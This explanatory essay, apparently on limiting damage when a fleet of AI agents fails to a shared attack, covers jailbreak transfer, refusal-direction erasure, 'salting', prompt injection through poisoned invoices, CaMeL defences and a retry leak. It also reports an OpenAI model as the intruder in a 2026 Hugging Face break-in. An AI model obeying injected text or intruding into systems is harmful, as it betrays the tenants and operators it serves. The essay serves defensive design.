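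The extra training may also have made each model easier to break on its own, which could explain part of this decline. The score is 1 both when every model needs its own attack and when no set of attacks reaches the target, so a pool whose models only get weaker can appear to have become more uniform. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tracked both effects in a third pool, of ten small models. The models' individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent, while the score for breaking 85 percent of the pool fell by 15 percent, which suggests that the models did come to share more weaknesses. In an experiment with 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits, a shared teacher lowered the score with no noticeable change in individual robustness.

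These jailbreaks targeted fairly small open models, and the attacker had access to the weights, so the numbers don't carry over to services that run frontier models. But different labels probably don't guarantee independence there either. An operator that buys models from five companies may have fewer than five independent families if some of those models learned from a common teacher.

### Altered copies of one model

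An operator that wants to keep a single strong model could try to make its copies differ. The easiest way is to vary the system prompt. Another is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the finished model a little further on new examples.

*Locking it down* (Vörös, 2025) compared both with LLM salting, a method from the security company Sophos. The name comes from password storage. Attackers can compute the scrambled forms of common passwords once and use the resulting table against any stolen database. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each user's password makes that table useless. Vörös argues that an attacker can likewise prepare jailbreaks once and use them against every product built on the same model.

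Salting builds on work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When they erased that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Vörös fine-tuned models with an extra penalty whenever their activations on harmful requests lined up with this direction. The models still refused, but with a different internal pattern from the one that the prepared jailbreaks exploited.

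For each of two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, Vörös collected 300 jailbreaks that always worked on the original model. On LLaMA-2, roughly 40 to 60 percent still worked after a system prompt change or ordinary fine-tuning. After salting, 2.75 percent worked on LLaMA-2 and 1.35 percent on Vicuna, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably had so little effect because it left the refusal direction almost unchanged. Fine-tuning all the variants on the same teacher's outputs may even make them share more weaknesses, as in the distillation experiments.

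None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted. All 300 jailbreaks were written before the model was salted, and Vörös reports no attempt to develop new ones against a salted model. This is a serious gap because, in the earlier test of nine defences, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke under an attacker that learned from failed attempts. A password salt is useful only because it makes the attacker start again for every user, since it doesn't make any single password harder to guess. Salting a model could help in the same way, but only if every tenant has a different salt and an attack on one salted copy fails on the others. Vörös doesn't report testing whether attacks transfer between salted copies. The training pushes each copy away from the original direction without choosing a new one, so two salted copies might well end up alike.

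Salting also targets refusals, which matter for jailbreaks. But a prompt injection often contains a request that the model would accept from its own user, such as paying an invoice, so there may be no refusal to protect. An operator that rents a closed model can't salt it without the developer's help. And thousands of salted copies would each have their own weights, which makes it much harder to batch requests from different tenants.

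Ordinary software has long used a similar defence. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) summarises a workshop that Schneider and Ken Birman organised for the US Air Force. It describes tools that randomly rearrange a program's memory or instructions without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on the usual arrangement then typically crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Windows Vista already randomised the operating system in this way. The protection works only with some probability, and attackers have broken several versions of it. The crashes are also a problem for an air force that needs its computers running.

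For a shuffle-sharded service, a crash is far better than a hijack because it triggers a retry on another worker. Language models have no equivalent of that crash. Changing the prompt or the weights may make an attack fail, but if the attack succeeds, the agent keeps running just as it did before the change.

### The case for one well-defended model

The debate over whether everyone should run the same software predates language models. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Schneier and five other security experts warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They thought the only way to stop this was to avoid a monoculture, a population of computers that all run the same software. Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why a common product suffers more infections, and both apply to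 a popular language model. A common product attracts more attackers, and each attempt to spread an infection is more likely to reach a machine that runs it.

Schneier later had second thoughts, which he set out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers with the same software still differ in their settings, updates and defences, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that the original argument had understated the drawbacks of diversity, since one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. Two or three products add very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America, and they give an attacker more components to choose from. An operator with three model families has much the same problems.

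The Air Force workshop separated three kinds of attack, which helps to explain why experts disagreed. (Fred Schneider, who also wrote about fail-stop processors, is not the same person as Bruce Schneier.)

- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can get one configuration right and use it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
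- **Trust attacks** use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker needs to find only one weak machine to get in.

AI agents face three kinds of threat. Needlessly broad permissions are a configuration problem, a malicious text that works on every copy of a model is a technology attack, and a worm that spreads through shared chats exploits trust. Mixing model families could help against technology attacks but make the other two threats harder to manage. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued that diversity can only be judged against a specific threat.

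Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Language models still lack a proven form of automated diversity, because salting has not been tested against attackers who adapt. The case for a monoculture has become stronger in some ways. The best and worst models in the competition differed by a factor of 17, so an operator would probably gain more by putting every tenant on the most resistant model than by using a variety of models. When the developer of that model fixes a weakness, one update protects every tenant. An operator with three model families has to wait for three developers and test its prompts and tools again after each change.

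An operator that chooses one model must accept that a successful attack may reach every tenant before the repair does. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, described the choice as either adopting monoculture for consistent risk management or avoiding it for survival. The workshop report recommended limiting how much the machines in a network trust each other and giving each one only the permissions it needs, which is useful with either choice.

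## Limits on damage that hold even if every agent fails

An operator that runs one model for every tenant has to plan for an attack that works on every tenant's agents. In the worst case, θ(x) = 1, and the poisoned input x hijacks every agent that reads it. The loss then depends on how many agents read x and what each of them can do afterwards. The operator has little control over how many agents read x when it arrives by email, on a web page or from another agent, but the operator does decide in advance what those agents can do.

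### Dividing authority instead of capacity

Shuffle sharding divides computing capacity among tenants, and an operator can divide authority among them too. Tenants share workers so that each has a spare if a worker crashes, but no tenant needs another's password. Each tenant's authority can therefore be completely separate, without the partial overlaps that let a breakout spread from worker to worker.

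Suppose a poisoned invoice hijacks rose's agent. Four kinds of limit still apply to it:

| Limit | How it works | What the hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials valid for one tenant | The service issues a temporary key when someone at rose logs in, and other tenants' systems refuse it | Misuse rose's own accounts |
| Separate data stores | Only rose's key opens the store that holds rose's records | Read, alter or leak rose's records |
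| A fresh sandbox for each session | The service destroys the agent's working files when the session ends | Do harm until then, or leave instructions in rose's stored memory |
| Spending and rate limits | The payment service keeps count and refuses anything over the limit | Spend up to the limit |

These limits work only if they hold even when an attacker controls every word the agent produces. If all tenants' records are in one database and the agent writes its own searches, a hijacked agent can leave out the condition that restricts a search to rose's records. The database therefore has to add that condition itself, based on the key. The opening-hours rule in AWS's clinic assistant fails this test because the agent supplies the hour. A spending limit of $1,000 per payment allows any number of payments, and a limit per session starts again with each new session, so the payment service has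 to keep a running total for each tenant over a fixed period, such as a day.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a related limit on a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. A gateway outside the models let each agent use only the tools for its role, so the agent that fetched documents could not run code. The agents were still easy to mislead. Attacks hidden in the results of tool calls succeeded 34 percent of the time, down from 43 percent, and attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31 percent. But no agent managed to use a tool outside its role. (The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o, and the gateway divided tools by role, although it could check the tenant in the same way.)

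A single agent with broader access can defeat these limits. If the operator also runs a support agent that can open every tenant's records, an attacker needs to hijack only that agent to reach them all.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Rose's agent can still do plenty of harm with rose's own money and data. A design called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits this by fixing the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model plans and a second one reads. If someone at rose asks the agent to pay an invoice, CaMeL works like this:

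1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, a quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number.
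4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's policies.

The design assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the quarantined model. If the invoice contains an instruction to email rose's customer list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email. The invoice can still supply a false account number, so the operator also needs a policy that allows payments only to accounts in rose's own supplier records.

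Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent hands out subtasks to others. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when every agent ran it separately. In every remaining success, one agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, whose planner trusted those instructions as if they came from a user. When agents were made to pass data separately from instructions, none of 4,745 attacks succeeded. However, the attacks came from a fixed set and did not adapt to the defence.

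Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating data from instructions lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to fix its program before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

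Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so these figures do not include the effect of protecting rose's account number. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured that effect in *The LLMbda Calculus* by running CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with another. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model, though every attack in the completed runs failed. These results are hard to reconcile with the description of CaMeL in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) as maintaining "comparable task performance". However, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own design.

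Their design lets the planner decide in advance which untrusted data to accept. With its checks always on, it completed 36 of 48 runs using the first of those models. Across three models, two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. No system that tracks where data comes from can block this without also blocking the same task when the file is genuine, because the user authorised the agent to act on the file.

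Garby and colleagues also found a weakness in how CaMeL retries. When a policy blocks an attempt, the block can reveal something about the secret data behind it. Code outside the interpreter then starts a new attempt without tracking this leak, so an attacker could learn a secret piece by piece over many retries.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

One objection to all these limits is that people want agents for open-ended work. Someone whose flight has been cancelled may tell an agent to sort it out. The agent might need the calendar, the airline's website, a hotel booking and a credit card, or something nobody expected. Permissions narrow enough to be safe will probably leave out something it needs.

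The evidence largely supports this objection. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require the agent to act on what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file. Many of the defences had looked good on earlier tests, which spelled out the whole task in the prompt, so a defence could ignore everything else without hurting the agent's performance. On the new tasks, some of the stricter defences used up to three times the usual computation, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

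Planning everything in advance is also much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for ordinary tools, and that roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that any given run never uses. The extra branches also give an attacker more options, because untrusted data can influence which branch the agent takes, even though it cannot add a step to the plan.

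The best reply is to limit the total consequences of an agent's actions instead of its individual permissions. A traveller can let an agent use any of twenty tools and still cap its spending at $1,000. The cap applies whichever tools the agent uses, so nobody has to predict which ones it will need.

Caps work only for harm that software can count, such as money spent, messages sent or records read. A cap on records read does little if one of those records contains a password to other systems. Secrets therefore need narrow permissions too, and data that an agent might delete needs a backup that the agent cannot reach.

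### Ten thousand agents with a thousand dollars each

A cap on each agent does not limit what all of them can lose together. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent instances, one for each tenant. Each can lose at most $1,000 a day, and on any given day each has a 0.1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.001 × $1,000 = $10,000 a day

This is true whether the agents fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about ten fail every day, and on 96 days out of 100 the loss is between $4,000 and $16,000, which the operator can budget for. If they all fail together, there is no loss on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day the operator and its tenants lose $10 million. The standard deviation of the daily loss is about $3,200 in the first case and $316,000 in the second, about 100 times as much.

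Suppose the operator adds a cap of $50,000 a day for the whole fleet. The table includes an intermediate case in which half the agents fail together on two days in 1,000.

| | Independent failures | Half fail together | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss, no fleet cap | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worst day to expect in several years | About $25,000 | $5 million | $10 million |
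| How often the cap binds | Practically never | 2 days in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Largest possible loss with the cap | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average daily loss with the cap | $10,000 | $100 | $50 |

With independent failures, the cap binds only if more than 50 agents fail on the same day, which has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁹, so the operator gives up almost nothing by imposing it. The cap cuts the worst loss by a factor of 200 when failures are correlated. The operator does not need to know θ(x) or how correlated the failures are. This matters because nobody has good measurements of either.

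Limits on individual agents would give the same guarantee only if each agent could lose no more than $5 a day, which would make most of them useless. With a fleet-wide cap, any one agent can still spend its full $1,000 on an unusual day, unless too many others do so at once.

The payment service cannot distinguish losses from honest payments. If the 10,000 agents normally spend $100 each a day, the fleet spends $1 million a day, and a $50,000 cap on all payments would block all further payments a little over an hour after midnight. The operator therefore has to cap something that is rare in honest use and common in theft, such as payments to accounts that a tenant has never paid before. Honest payments of that kind must normally total well under $50,000 a day. Attackers will then look for thefts that the cap doesn't count, such as inflated bills from a supplier that the tenant already pays.

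All tenants also share the running total, so it can undo their isolation, as the LiteLLM gateway's cooldown records did. A faulty counter could stop payments in every region. The operator can reduce this risk by splitting the cap in advance, for example into $10,000 for each of five regions, so that enforcing one region's limit doesn't depend on what the others have spent.

### Using up the cap on purpose

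A fleet-wide cap gives attackers a new way to deny service to everyone, and it doesn't require hijacking any agents. Someone could open 50 accounts and have the agent in each send $1,000 to another account they control. They would get the money back, minus fees, but the transfers would use up the fleet's $50,000 limit, and no other agent could pay a new supplier until the next day. A single tenant that runs 50 agents could do the same.

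An operator could defend against this by shuffle sharding the money. Suppose the operator splits the $50,000 into 50 pools of $1,000 and assigns each tenant two pools at random. If a tenant's first pool is empty, the payment service tries the second. A single tenant can then drain at most two pools, and it completely blocks only the tenants assigned the same two, about 1 in 1,225. Retries work here, as they do for crashed workers, because an empty pool is easy to detect.

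The pools add up to $50,000, so they limit the damage from a common failure exactly as a single cap does. If poisoned inputs hijack the whole fleet, every pool runs out, as intended. The pools have the usual weakness that 50 tenants who deliberately drain theirs will block about three-quarters of the others. The operator can make this harder by giving new accounts a lower limit until they have some history.

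The operator also has to decide what happens to payments above the cap. Holding them for a person to approve does less damage than refusing them, because it delays legitimate payments instead of blocking them. But an attacker can flood the approvers too, and people checking thousands of payments a day will probably not check them carefully.

### Slowing an attack down

An update to the model, the shared part of the system prompt or a tool can change every agent at once. It makes sense to release such updates in stages, to limit how many agents fail before somebody notices. If only 100 of the 10,000 tenants get a new version at first and it turns out to be easy to hijack, they can lose at most $100,000 a day, compared with $10 million if all the tenants had it.

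The first stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. Suppose the new version causes one visible failure per 1,000 tenants per day. With 100 tenants in the first stage, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 50 percent in the first week and takes 30 days to reach 95 percent. An attacker who has found a weakness in the new version can also wait until every tenant is running it, so staged release protects better against accidents than against patient attackers. When the change is a security fix, staged release also leaves the last tenants exposed to an attack that the operator already knows how to stop.

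The operator can also delay content that many tenants share, such as new packages, tool descriptions and web pages that its agents fetch through a common cache. During the delay, decoy agents with the same weights but fake credentials and fake money can read the content. Identical weights help here, because an input that hijacks the tenants' agents will probably hijack the decoys too. If θ(x) is 0.5, five decoy runs will catch the attack 97 percent of the time. If it is 0.02, the operator needs about 150 runs for similar confidence. Attacks written for one tenant's context could still get past the decoys. The delay would also make agents too slow for many tasks, such as reading email.

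If prevention fails, the operator needs a way to stop the whole fleet. Telling the agents to stop is not enough, because a hijacked agent may ignore the instruction. The operator should instead cancel their credentials at the services that accept them. The loss then depends on how fast the agents can do damage and how long the operator takes to act:

loss before the stop ≤ number of agents × loss per agent per hour × hours until the stop

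If each agent's $1,000 daily allowance is released evenly over the day, at about $42 an hour, a fully hijacked fleet loses roughly $417,000 an hour. Stopping it after ten minutes instead of three hours, the improvement Airbnb achieved on its gateway, would reduce the loss from $1.25 million to about $69,000. Without that rate limit, the agents could spend the whole day's allowance in the first minute, and stopping them after ten minutes would save nothing.

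It also needs someone to identify which agents to stop. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the intruder moved through the company's internal systems for most of four days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI did not acknowledge until 21 July that the intruder was one of its models.

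Stopping every agent takes the service away from every tenant, which is the outage that shuffle sharding tries to prevent. Anyone who can set off a false alarm can cause this outage. An operator could reduce the harm by first suspending only agents' actions on the outside world, such as making payments, sending messages and deleting files. Tenants could still use their agents to search and write drafts while engineers investigated.

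### Insurers and a thousand claims at once

An insurer with 10,000 customers has the same problem as an operator with 10,000 agents. The insurer collects a premium from each customer and expects a few claims a year. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, explains that this works if the claims are largely independent. But an attack that a machine can easily repeat against thousands of targets makes the claims arrive together, which insurers call accumulation risk. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims at once.

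In 2025 and 2026, American insurers responded mainly by seeking permission to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley had proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The Insurance Services Office, whose policy wording many American insurers use, wrote a standard exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

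AIG obtained permission to exclude AI from its policies but said it had no current plans to do so. But Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the standard exclusion or something broader, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Cyber insurers were still working out what their own policies meant. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes reviews at MSIG, QBE and Beazley in August 2026. Most cyber policies are written to cover a security event, such as a break-in. A hijacked agent that misuses access its owner deliberately gave it may not count as one.

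Until insurers settle this, many of them may be covering AI without having priced it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI was in ordinary policies that do not mention it, and that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write AIUC's study, but also that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

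Besides accumulation, insurers are retreating because lawsuits over generative AI have multiplied and they have little data for setting prices. The claims so far have mostly been separate disputes, such as a defamation suit against Google and a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented. The claims history does not include the event Kalinich described, in which one fault in a model causes thousands of losses at once. CSIS points to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as an example of such an event in ordinary software.

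Some insurers do offer AI-specific cover, usually with a limit for each customer. Armilla's is up to $25 million and AIUC's up to $50 million. Like a limit on each agent, these limits don't cap the total when many customers claim at once. If one fault led to full claims from 1,000 customers with $25 million of cover each, the total would be $25 billion. Reuters quotes a Munich Re estimate that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

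Insurers may eventually push operators towards the controls described here. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover and premiums could depend on permission controls, monitoring and rules about when a person must approve an action. A fleet-wide cap would be especially useful to an insurer because it sets a known maximum on what one operator can lose in a day. But thousands of unrelated companies may run the same model, and no company's cap limits their combined losses. CSIS therefore proposes that the American government cover catastrophic AI losses above a certain total, as it has done for terrorism since 2002.
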